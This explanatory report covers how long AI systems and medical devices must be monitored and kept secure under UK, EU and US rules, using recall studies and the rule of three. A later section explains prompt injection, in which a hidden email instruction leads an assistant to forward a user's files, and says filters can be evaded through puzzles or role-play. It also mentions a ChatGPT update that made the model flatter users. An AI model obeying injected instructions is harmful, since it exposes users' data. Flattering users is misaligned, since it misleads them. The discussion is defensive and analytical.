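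*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers better evidence that flaws come to light where people search. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies that could not get the model. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws, then shifted toward other companies' software. Those who had worked only on the first group's software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose which companies got access and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. Still, the researchers' shift suggests that many flaws in the other companies' products could have been found earlier if someone had looked.

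A manufacturer therefore cannot treat ten years without a reported flaw as proof that its product is secure. A new search tool can expose flaws in both old and new versions, and attackers can use it on products that no longer receive fixes. This also applies to AI systems, because they run on ordinary software. Errors in a model's answers are different because ordinary users may run into them by chance. How soon that happens depends on how much people use the system.

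### How many uses does it take?

Suppose a system has completed *n* uses without a certain kind of error, and the true chance of the error in each use is *p*. If the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* tests produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For instance, a drug trial with 1,000 patients and no cases of liver failure can only rule out a rate above 3 in 1,000. If a million people later took the drug, up to 3,000 could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial.

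To rule out an error rate above 1 in 100,000, a provider needs 300,000 uses without an error. That would take 30 years for a clinic network that reads 10,000 X-rays a year, and a little over seven hours for a chatbot with a million uses a day. If a law required three years of monitoring for both, the chatbot would have more than a billion uses, while the clinics would have 30,000, enough to rule out only rates above 1 in 10,000.

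The amount of use a system gets can therefore matter more than the time since its release. A duty to monitor could last until the system has been used a set number of times, perhaps with a minimum period in years. But heavy use also puts more people at risk before anyone finds the fault, so the chatbot provider needs to look for errors from the first hour. Nearly 20 million Americans took at least one of the five drugs withdrawn between September 1997 and September 1998, according to figures that Lasser and colleagues cite. Three of the five had been on sale for less than two years.

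### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that people notice and report every error. If they report only a fraction *q* of errors, the bound rises to 3/(*nq*). With 10% reporting, the clinics would need 3 million X-rays instead of 300,000, which would take them 300 years.

Uses also have to be independent. Suppose 300,000 X-rays come from 30 hospitals, and a fault affects every image from one model of scanner. The X-rays then count as only 30 independent tests, one for each hospital, so even with a clean record, up to about 10% of hospitals could have the problem. A provider looking for such faults would do better to add hospitals than to collect more images from the same ones.

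Attackers also break this assumption. If it held, five million tests of FFmpeg's faulty line without a failure would put the chance of failure below about 1 in 1.7 million. That might be true for ordinary videos, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can build a video that triggers it every time. The rule of three can support a shorter period of monitoring for accidental errors, but it doesn't justify ending security fixes.

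Finally, the system and its surroundings have to stay the same, so the count of uses restarts after an update or a change in the mix of patients. If the clinics' provider replaces the model every year, each version gets only 10,000 uses, and a clean record never rules out a rate below 3 in 10,000.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms develop gradually in each person, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill that a doctor no longer practises. Having more users does not reveal these harms any sooner. If dependence takes six months to develop, it will not show up in a million people who each use a chatbot for one day, so the provider has to follow the same people for at least six months.

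*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. In principle, that is enough messages to rule out an independent error that occurs in more than 1 in 100,000 of them, but four weeks is too short to show what happens after a year. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

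For lost skills, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight such growths. They compared examinations carried out without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

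A hospital could miss such a loss of skill for as long as the AI tool works, because the tool makes up for it. The loss would show when the tool fails or the provider withdraws it. Counting the tool's errors will not reveal the loss, however many examinations the tool handles, so the hospital would have to test its doctors without the tool from time to time for as long as they rely on it. Slow harms also make compensation difficult, since symptoms may appear only after the expiry period has ended.

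## How long must medical devices be watched?

A company that sells a medical device in Great Britain must monitor it until the last unit sold reaches the end of its expected lifetime. European Union guidance sets almost the same period. The United States has no general period and relies mostly on reports of individual accidents. In Britain and the EU, the manufacturer estimates the lifetime itself, and this estimate determines how long the duty lasts. The estimate is hard to check for software because software does not wear out.

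### The British rule

*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, in force since 16 June 2025, set a surveillance period for each model of device. The period begins on the day the manufacturer first supplies the model and ends when the lifetime of the last device supplied runs out. "Lifetime" means any shelf life plus the time for which the manufacturer expects the device to perform as intended.

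During this period the company has to collect complaints, incident reports and feedback from users, follow safety news about similar products, and look for trends. It also has to write up the results every three years for the lowest risk class (class I), every two years for class IIa, and every year for the classes above. The company does not routinely send these reports to the MHRA, but it must hand over the latest one within three working days of a request.

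Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. The company normally has 15 days to report one after learning of it, but only 10 days if someone has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health, and 2 days if the incident seriously threatens public health.

The MHRA would like manufacturers to monitor devices for longer than the law requires. Its *Introduction and scope* notes that hospitals may keep large imaging systems running past their validated life because it makes economic sense, and that new parts can extend that life further, so it encourages manufacturers to collect data for as long as a device could reasonably remain in use. The MHRA's *Requirements of the manufacturer's PMS system* adds that new safety problems can arise at any point in that time, but acknowledges that monitoring beyond the legal period is voluntary. The MHRA says it will consider consulting on extending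 the duty in proportion to a device's risk.

The rule covers only devices supplied since it took effect. The X-ray tool in the earlier example was last sold in December 2022, so it stays under the older requirements even though hospitals keep using it until 2030.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells the first copy of a new X-ray tool in January 2028 and the last in December 2031. It has validated the tool for seven years, meaning it has evidence that the tool will perform as intended for that long. The last hospital using the tool switches it off in December 2042.

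| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | First sale; surveillance begins |
| January 2035 | The first copy reaches the end of its lifetime |
| December 2038 | The last copy reaches the end of its lifetime; required surveillance ends |
| December 2042 | The last hospital stops using the tool |

Hospitals use the tool for four years, from 2039 to 2042, while the company has no duty to look for faults. The first buyer gets almost eleven years of surveillance and the last buyer gets seven. One more sale in December 2034 would have extended surveillance for every buyer to December 2041.

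If the tool is in class IIa, the company must write five reports, the first by January 2030 and the fifth by January 2038. The next would be due in January 2040, after the period has ended, so the company never has to report on the final eleven months.

The end date for records is less clear. The company must keep its surveillance documents for the surveillance period or for ten years, whichever is longer (15 years for implants), but the 2024 regulations do not specify when the ten years start. If they start with the first sale, the surveillance period is longer, and the company can destroy the documents in December 2038. If they start with the last sale, it must keep them until December 2041. Some records would outlast the tool only if the ten years start when the company writes each document, in which case it would have to keep a report from January 2038 until January 2048. When a patient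 learns in 2042 of a tumour missed in 2037, the company could already have lawfully deleted the complaints it received in 2037.

The duty to report serious incidents may continue after the surveillance period ends. The regulations expressly limit trend reporting to that period, but they give no end date for reporting a single serious incident. If a hospital tells the company in 2041 that the tool missed a tumour, the company may still have to inform the MHRA, but it does not have to ask other hospitals whether the same thing has happened there.

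### The EU rule and its pending reform

In December 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators chaired by the European Commission, published the guidance MDCG 2025-10. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR* that manufacturers must collect data continuously from the first sale until the end of the "intended lifetime" of the last device sold. In the example, the dates are the same as in Britain, January 2028 to December 2038. The European Commission notes that such guidance is not legally binding.

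Article 86 of the EU's binding Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires a safety update report at least once a year for devices in classes IIb and III, and at least every two years for class IIa. The EU rule on records is clearer than the British one. Article 10 requires manufacturers to keep the technical documentation, which includes the surveillance plan, for at least ten years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 years for implants. In the example, the ten years end in December 2041, a year before the last hospital stops using the tool.

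EU lawmakers are considering the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would make safety update reports less frequent and move some software into lower risk classes. It would also give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, serious decline in health or public health threat.

The Commission also wants to abolish the five-year limit on certificates, which companies need to sell all but the simplest devices. Instead, an outside certifier would review each device periodically, in proportion to its risk. The change matters most for products that stay on sale for a long time. The company in the example sells its tool for less than four years, so it would not have to renew its certificate even under the present rule.

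The Commission estimates that its measures would save more than €3 billion a year. It argues that heavy requirements can push small manufacturers to withdraw useful devices, which also harms patients. Reporting less often is a reasonable saving for a product that behaves the same way from year to year, but it is riskier for AI tools. In Kopanitsa's study, two hospital systems lost much of their calibration within six months, so even a yearly report could arrive late. The risk would depend largely on whether the company acts on the data it collects between reports.

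The reform is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The full Parliament plans to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Who decides how long software lasts?

The manufacturer decides, and writes the device's lifetime into its surveillance plan. British regulations define that lifetime as the period for which the manufacturer "expects" the device to work, while guidance from the regulator, the MHRA, defines it as the period for which the manufacturer has "validated" that it will. The regulations' standard is easier to meet, and according to the guidance, the legislation is authoritative.

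Engineers can validate the life of an artificial hip by loading it millions of times in a machine and measuring the wear. An X-ray program would pass any such test, because its millionth answer to the same image is as good as its first. But the images, patients and staff change, and a company in 2028 cannot test its tool on the scanners of 2035. It could run the finished tool on X-rays from each of the past ten years to see how well its accuracy holds up. Davis and colleagues did something similar with their kidney models. Such a test shows how past changes would have affected the tool's accuracy, which is useful evidence but doesn't guarantee how accurate it will be after future changes. Results may also differ between hospitals, so a single lifetime for every copy is a rough estimate at best.

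The end of the lifetime is also harder to notice in software. The MHRA gives the example of an implant validated for ten years, which doctors may leave in place until it begins to fail. An X-ray tool that has drifted gives no comparable sign and still returns a score for every image.

A manufacturer can apparently shorten its duty by declaring a short lifetime. The surveillance part of the British regulations sets no minimum and does not require the company to justify its figure. If the company in the example declared two years instead of seven, surveillance would end in December 2033, and hospitals would use the tool for nine years without it. Requiring validation would stop a company from claiming a longer life than its evidence supports, but a company with evidence for seven years could still declare two. The FBI notice on software lives of a few months suggests that very short lifetimes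 do occur.

A hospital may refuse to pay for a tool that its maker expects to work for only two years, and the MHRA can ask for the plan and question the figure. The ten-year minimum for keeping records applies however short the lifetime is. But a short lifetime may also help the company if something goes wrong later. Under the British rules, a malfunction counts as an incident only if the hospital was following the device's instructions, and those could tell hospitals to stop using it after two years. The company would find it harder to avoid reporting a missed tumour, because the definition separately covers any wrong result from a diagnostic device that informs treatment, whether or not the hospital followed the instructions.

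A regulator could reduce the problem by basing the period on how long hospitals actually use such tools. The MHRA already advises manufacturers to estimate the longest reasonably foreseeable period of use from experience with similar products, and to revise the estimate as data come in. That estimate currently guides only the voluntary monitoring. With a hosted model, the provider can also end access when the lifetime ends, which prevents unmonitored use but may leave the hospital without a tool.

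### The American approach

American duties depend more on events than on a device's age. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. They must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or 5 if they need to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too.

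The FDA can also order a manufacturer to run a surveillance study under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This power covers only some devices in the middle and upper risk classes, such as those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health. The FDA can usually require no more than 36 months of surveillance, though it can order longer studies of devices that many children will use. If the company in the example started a three-year study on the first day of sale, the study would end in January 2031, eleven months before the company sold the last copy and almost twelve years before the last hospital stopped using the tool. An ordered study can answer a specific question about a device, but it is too short to monitor the device for its lifetime.

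For AI devices, the FDA has so far relied on advice and on approving some planned changes in advance. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that companies describe any plans for monitoring performance when they apply to sell an AI device. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of such devices in everyday use. Neither document requires companies to monitor drift.

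### What accident reports miss

Babic and colleagues examined how well the American reports work for AI. They linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Neither is a radiology tool, although radiology makes up 78% of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The makers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting, so the products are not necessarily worse than the rest. Nobody can calculate a failure rate because the database does not record how often people use each device.

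The date of the event was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general. None of the AI reports gave a location. Without a date and a place, an investigator can hardly tell whether a fault appeared after a hospital changed its scanner or its mix of patients.

The categories also cause confusion. The database contained two deaths, both of people who had used the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, the device had nothing to do with either. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake and the software had worked properly.

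Drift poses a more basic problem, because it may not be visible in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. A doctor who sees one of the healthy patients has nothing to report, and the American system has no form for reporting the pattern across all 100. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it instead of reporting it.

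British rules come closer to covering this. A wrong diagnostic result counts as an incident if it informs treatment. The manufacturer must report a significant rise in the frequency of incidents if the rise could seriously change its assessment of the risks, but it still depends on hospitals to tell it about wrong results.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in a device's training data or conditions of use. They accept that manufacturers will not always know when a hospital's patients have changed. As an alternative, they discuss a label, like those on food, that shows which patients the company tested the device on. A hospital could use the label to check, before using the device, whether its own patients are different, but the label could not show that a device which once suited the hospital no longer does.

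### How soon recalls come

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Of the recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 were for delays or loss of function. Manufacturers began 79 recalls (43%) within a year of FDA clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for all devices that took the same route to market.

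That route, called 510(k), requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It does not require a clinical trial of the new device. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for the other recalled devices.

The 43% figure counts recalls, and one device can have several. It also exaggerates early problems, as the medians for medicines do. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a Kaplan–Meier estimate. The last column below shows the yearly rate implied by their figures.

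| Age of device | Share with no recall so far | Yearly recall rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 years | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 91.8% | 0.9% |

In the second row, 93.5 / 96.6 = 0.968, so 3.2% of the devices with no recall in their first year had one in the next two years, or about 1.6% a year. The yearly rate in the fourth and fifth years is roughly a quarter of the rate in the first. Even so, more than half of the devices recalled within five years (4.8 percentage points out of 8.2) had their first recall after the first year, when a one-year monitoring period would already have ended.

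A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat longer median delay of 458 days from approval to recall. It covered 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43 by August 2024. A quarter of the recalls came about three years or more after approval. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier study, reported the same median as 1.2 years, but it covered the same 903 devices, so the two are not independent evidence. Neither median accounts for how new the devices were.

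Problems with how people used the device were the most common kind in Ren's study, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled products. Such problems can arise when a hospital uses a tool in a setting unlike the one where its maker tested it, so they can start long after release, when a new hospital or department adopts the tool.

These studies provide little evidence about the later years of long-lived devices. The FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by August 2024, so at least 400 of the 1,357 have been on the market for little more than two years. The table's figures go no further than five years, while surveillance of the tool in the worked example is required for almost eleven.

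### Are early recalls a good sign?

A defender of the present system could reply that early recalls show it working. No test before release finds every fault, and it is better for a company to correct an error in the first year than in the fifth, after many more patients have had a wrong result. On this view, good surveillance should produce a recall rate that is high in the first year and then falls. More than nine in ten devices also reached five years without a recall.

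The reply is partly right, because somebody did notice these faults, and a regulator that saw no recalls at all should worry more. But an early recall is good news only if an earlier test could not have caught the fault. In the study by Lee and colleagues, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and type of company. This suggests that patients may have found some faults that a trial would have found first, although companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways. Repairs can also be slow. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them for more than three years.

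The public warning system also seems to have missed many of the faults. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's accident reports and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The makers may have learned of the problems from private complaints or their own tests, which would count in favour of company monitoring. But a hospital reading the public reports would have had no warning for about half of the devices.

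The recall rate may fall because devices have fewer undiscovered faults as they age, or because people look less hard for faults once a tool has become routine. Recall data cannot separate these explanations, and the second is a serious possibility for drift, which produces no accident report. Companies also correct some faults through ordinary software updates that they do not label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues left these out.

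A regulator could find out by having hospitals run the same kind of test on each tool every year, such as 500 recent X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. If older tools passed as often as new ones, the case for monitoring tools less as they age would be much stronger. Lee and colleagues propose a clearance with a similar effect, which would lapse after a set time unless the company supplied new evidence that the device works. This would reverse the incentive in the British rule, because a company that stopped collecting evidence would lose the right to keep selling its product. Copies that hospitals had already bought would need a separate rule.

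## How long must software be kept secure?

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require companies that supply software or connected devices in the EU to deal with security flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product, and normally for at least five years. The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, so it does not apply to the chest X-ray tool. It covers many other AI products that people download or buy as part of a device.

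Reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026. When a company learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send details. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. On 27 July 2026, the European Commission issued non-binding guidance on how it interprets the Act. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the reporting duties also cover products released before December 2027 and continue after the support period ends. If attackers exploit an old program in 2038, the company may have to report the attack and warn its users without having to supply a fix.

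### Choosing the support period

A manufacturer must base the support period on what users can reasonably expect, the nature and purpose of the product, and any other EU law that determines its lifetime. It may also consider how long competitors support similar products, how long the operating system will be available, and how long suppliers will support the main components. It must record its reasons, and regulators can ask to see them. The British device rules, by contrast, let a manufacturer declare a short lifetime without justifying it.

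Companies must keep a product secure for at least five years, and for longer if they expect people to use it longer. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list routers, operating systems and video-editing programs among the products that people often use for more than five years (Springlex's online edition of the law, *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*, 2024). A company can choose a shorter period only if it expects people to use the product for less than five years, and the recitals give the example of a contact-tracing app for a pandemic. If companies keep choosing periods that are too short for a category of products, the Commission can set a minimum for that category.

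The test is how long people use the product, not how soon a better one appears. Someone who buys a dictation program outright may keep it long after its speech model has fallen behind. An AI company might argue that nobody will use its models for five years because they are out of date within one, but that doesn't meet the test.

The company must tell buyers the month and year support will end, and notify users when that date arrives if the product makes this possible. It must also keep each security update available for at least ten years after issuing it, so people who reinstall an old program can still get the fixes.

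Late buyers of downloaded software may get less support than early ones. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, treats every copy of a version as placed on the market on the day the company first offers that version. The final text keeps this approach, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Suppose a company first sells a dictation program in January 2028, with support until January 2033. A law firm that buys the same version in January 2032 gets one year of support. Each unit of a handheld dictation recorder, however, has its own date, so one that the company first supplies in January 2032 should get at least five years, until January 2037.

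However, the software company may not be able to rely on the five-year minimum. If it plans to sell the program for four years and expects each buyer to use it for five, it would have to keep the program secure for about nine years to cover expected use.

### Dropping old versions

Software companies often release new versions every few months. A company that released three a year and had to repair each of them for five years would be maintaining fifteen versions at once. The Act therefore lets companies repair only the newest version, if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without extra hardware or software costs.

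The final guidance defines additional costs as burdens beyond those of a normal update, such as buying new hardware or replacing infrastructure. The March draft counted staff time, routine testing and changes to settings as normal effort. For AI products, these can be the main cost of changing versions. A bank that updates its fraud-detection model without resetting the cut-off could face a surge of false alarms. Clinics could have the same problem with the tuberculosis software tested in Ho Chi Minh City. Under the draft's interpretation, the manufacturer could stop repairing the old version and leave the bank to pay for recalibration.

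New hardware counts as an additional cost. If the new version of a dictation program contains a larger speech model that some customers' computers don't have enough memory to run, the company must keep fixing the old version until its support period ends.

### Which AI products does the Act cover?

How long software must be kept secure depends mainly on where it runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the final guidance, an app installed on a phone is a product under the Act, but a web application opened only in a browser usually is not.

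| How people get the AI model | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Inside a program they download or a device they buy | Yes, if a company supplies it commercially |
| On the provider's servers, through a browser | Usually not |
| On the provider's servers, through the provider's own app | Yes, as far as the app needs the model in order to work |
| On another company's servers, through an independent developer's app | The app, but usually not the model |
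| As a free download from a public repository | Usually not, unless the supplier makes money from it |

The third row reflects an exception for remote processing. The Act treats a service on a distant server as part of a product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer developed the service or had it developed. A chatbot app cannot answer questions without the model behind it, so the Act covers both. The Act does not cover the same model when people use it in a browser, although a provider that repairs the model for app users would normally repair it for everyone.

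An independent developer is in a weaker position. According to *AI in every product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, any business that builds an AI model into a product and sells it under its own name counts as the manufacturer. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company can weaken the app's security by changing the model overnight, or it can withdraw the model altogether. The developer could therefore owe five years of support for an app whose main component it does not control.

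The support period may be shorter for subscription software because, according to the recitals, some of it becomes unavailable when the subscription expires, so people are no longer using it. Larger companies that provide only cloud services fall under a separate EU directive, which covers the security of their systems and sets no support period.

The Act covers free open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially, for example by charging for it, using it to sell other services, or demanding personal data for unrelated purposes. Stewards, the organisations that give free projects sustained support, have lighter duties. But a company that builds a free component into a commercial product must deal with that component's flaws for as long as it supports the product. An AI model's file can itself contain malicious code. CMS mentions about 100 models on a large public repository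 that run such code as soon as someone loads them.

It is unclear how open-weight models fit these rules. The European Union defines open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A developer may publish a model's weights but keep the training code private, or forbid some uses. If the exemption then does not apply, a company that gives the model away could still count as a manufacturer, since commercial supply can be free of charge. The Act offers little guidance because, as Mayoral-Vilches points out in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), it mentions artificial intelligence only when referring to the AI Act.

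### Consumer law and the British rules

Two EU directives from 2019 give consumers a separate right to updates, which has applied since January 2022. The seller must make sure that consumers receive the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the product as they were entitled to expect. For a one-off purchase of software, this duty lasts as long as the consumer may reasonably expect, given the product's type and purpose. For a subscription, it lasts as long as the contract.

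The directives do not specify how many years a seller must provide updates for software bought in a one-off purchase, so a court may have to settle disagreements. They also give no rights to hospitals or employers. But they cover digital services as well as downloaded programs, so a person who pays to use a chatbot in a browser has a right to security updates that the Cyber Resilience Act does not provide. The seller must supply these updates and may have to get them from the developer.

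Since April 2024, Britain has required manufacturers of connected consumer devices, such as phones and smart speakers, to publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, with an end date. The rules set no minimum length, so a company could sell a smart speaker with six months of updates if it published that fact. From December 2027, the same speaker would need at least five years of support in the EU, unless people were likely to use it for less time.

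The argument for disclosure is that buyers can compare support periods and choose the longer one, which rewards manufacturers for offering more. This only works if buyers notice the end date, believe it matters, and can act when it arrives.

### When people keep using unsupported software

Microsoft released Windows 10 in July 2015 and stopped supplying free security updates to most users on 14 October 2025. It had published the date years in advance, but the web analytics firm StatCounter estimated that about 40% of the world's Windows computers were still running the system at the time.

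Windows 11 was a free upgrade, but many older computers could not run it because it needs a security chip and a fairly recent processor. Their owners could buy a new computer, install a different operating system, join an extended update programme, or carry on without fixes. Microsoft offered consumers one extra year of updates, which was free in the European Economic Area and elsewhere cost $30 or required meeting certain other conditions. Businesses could buy up to three years. The price was $61 per computer for the first year and doubled each year, so all three years cost $427.

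Microsoft supported Windows 10 for ten years, twice the minimum in the Cyber Resilience Act, but many computers outlasted that support. Knowing when support would end did not help owners who could not afford a new computer. Under the Act, a company could not drop the old version early if the upgrade required a new computer, but that requirement would not extend the support period.

Microsoft also went on writing fixes for the paid programme. Once a company has written a fix for paying customers, giving it to everyone else costs relatively little, so the end of free support was partly a commercial decision. The security of AI products depends on such decisions too. For example, a dictation program supported until 2033 is not secure if its operating system stopped receiving fixes in 2028.

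### What does it mean to fix a model?

Programmers usually repair an ordinary flaw, such as the one in FFmpeg, by changing a few lines of code, and the rest of the program works as before. Much of an AI product is ordinary software, which they can repair in the same way. The model itself is harder to repair because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, and engineers can seldom remove a weakness by correcting a small group of them.

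Prompt injection is the best-known example. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Suppose an AI assistant summarises a user's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's files to the attacker. If the assistant obeys, the attacker gets the files without breaking into the user's computer.

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into a form that expected a name or an address. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model doesn't separate the two. It predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before, whether the user or an attacker wrote it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete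 fix.

Companies can still make the attack harder, for example by putting a filter around the model that blocks suspicious text. However, Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that attackers can hide instructions in puzzles or role-play that the main model can decode but a small filter cannot. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more, but it would make every request slower and more expensive. A strict filter may also block harmless requests.

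A company could instead retrain the model to ignore such instructions, or replace it with a newer one. Either can change behaviour that customers rely on, as when OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible, so that customers can install the fix alone. A retrained model combines the fix and any other changes in one set of weights, so a customer who wants to keep the old behaviour may have to keep the weakness too.

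Another approach is to limit the damage a successful attack can do. The email assistant could ask the user before it forwards anything. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a security product in which a language model chooses how to respond to attacks on customers' computers. The computers carry out only approved commands, staff can review the model's choices, and simple rules take over if the model is unavailable. Limits like these need less updating than a filter because they do not depend on recognising each new attack, but they make the product less useful. The person who proposed one defence admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to the news site The Record.

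The Act does not make clear what a manufacturer must do when a vulnerability has no complete fix. It defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection. It also bans products with known exploitable vulnerabilities from the market, which, read literally, could exclude almost every AI assistant that reads outside text. But the ban depends on the manufacturer's own assessment of the risks, and Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Act as a whole requires a process for handling flaws rather than a flawless product, though the paper does not address whether prompt injection fits the Act. A manufacturer could therefore probably comply by reducing the risk, documenting what remains, and updating its defences as attacks change. When support ends, the weakness will remain and the defences will stop improving.

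### The case for long support and the case for short support

The main argument for long support is that users cannot protect themselves. Most have neither the source code nor the skill to repair a program. People still find flaws in code that is ten or twenty years old, and they find more now that AI models can search for them.

Attackers have also become faster. Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits (working methods of attack). The median time from the disclosure of a flaw to an exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021 and zero in 2025. The share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. These figures probably exaggerate the change, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 and first exploited in 2028 would not yet be in the data. Mayoral-Vilches also works for a company that develops AI security tools, and the paper recommends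 continuous defence by such tools. Even a smaller fall would matter to people with unsupported products, who had time to find a replacement when attacks came two years after disclosure but may have none now.

Faster attacks also make support less effective, since a fix that arrives after the first attack is too late for some users. A late fix still protects everyone the attackers have not yet reached, while an unsupported product gets no fix.

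The case for short support is mostly about cost, especially for small companies. Koutidis and colleagues describe how six engineers at a small firm prepared one product for the Act, starting in October 2025. The engineers worked through 42 legal objectives, and most of the gaps they found were in documentation. Often the protection existed, but nobody had approved the policy or filed the evidence. The project did not aim to declare the product compliant, so more work remained. Several of the researchers work for the firm, which also develops the compliance platform they used.

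This is evidence that getting ready is a burden, but it is weak evidence of how the cost of a fifth year of support compares with that of a second. Much of the paperwork is a one-off task, and the researchers expected the extra computing to be modest. They also gave the AI component its own support period, which could help a company plan to replace an ageing model while keeping the software around it. The company would still have to address flaws in the model, because the Act makes manufacturers responsible for every component until support for the whole product ends.

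Maintaining old versions also takes up the time of people who could be improving new ones. This is a particular problem for AI, because a company retraining a 2028 model in 2033 needs to have kept the training data, the code, the tests and someone who understands them. The rule on free upgrades removes much of this burden, because the company can move its customers to the new version and stop repairing the old one. The burden remains when the new version needs better hardware. Customers are also least able to move in those cases, so ending support early would save the company the most money and leave its customers with the greatest risk.

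## How long do AI laws require monitoring and records?

The European Union's AI Act will require providers to monitor high-risk AI systems throughout their lifetime and to keep design documents for ten years. But providers and deployers may delete most usage logs after six months. Laws in California, New York and South Korea impose fewer duties and mostly use five-year periods.

The Act classes a system as high-risk either because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The listed uses include hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The products include medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, so a chest X-ray tool would usually be high-risk.

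No provider has to meet the high-risk duties yet. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to actively collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime". Providers must check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements and, where relevant, analyse how the systems interact with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

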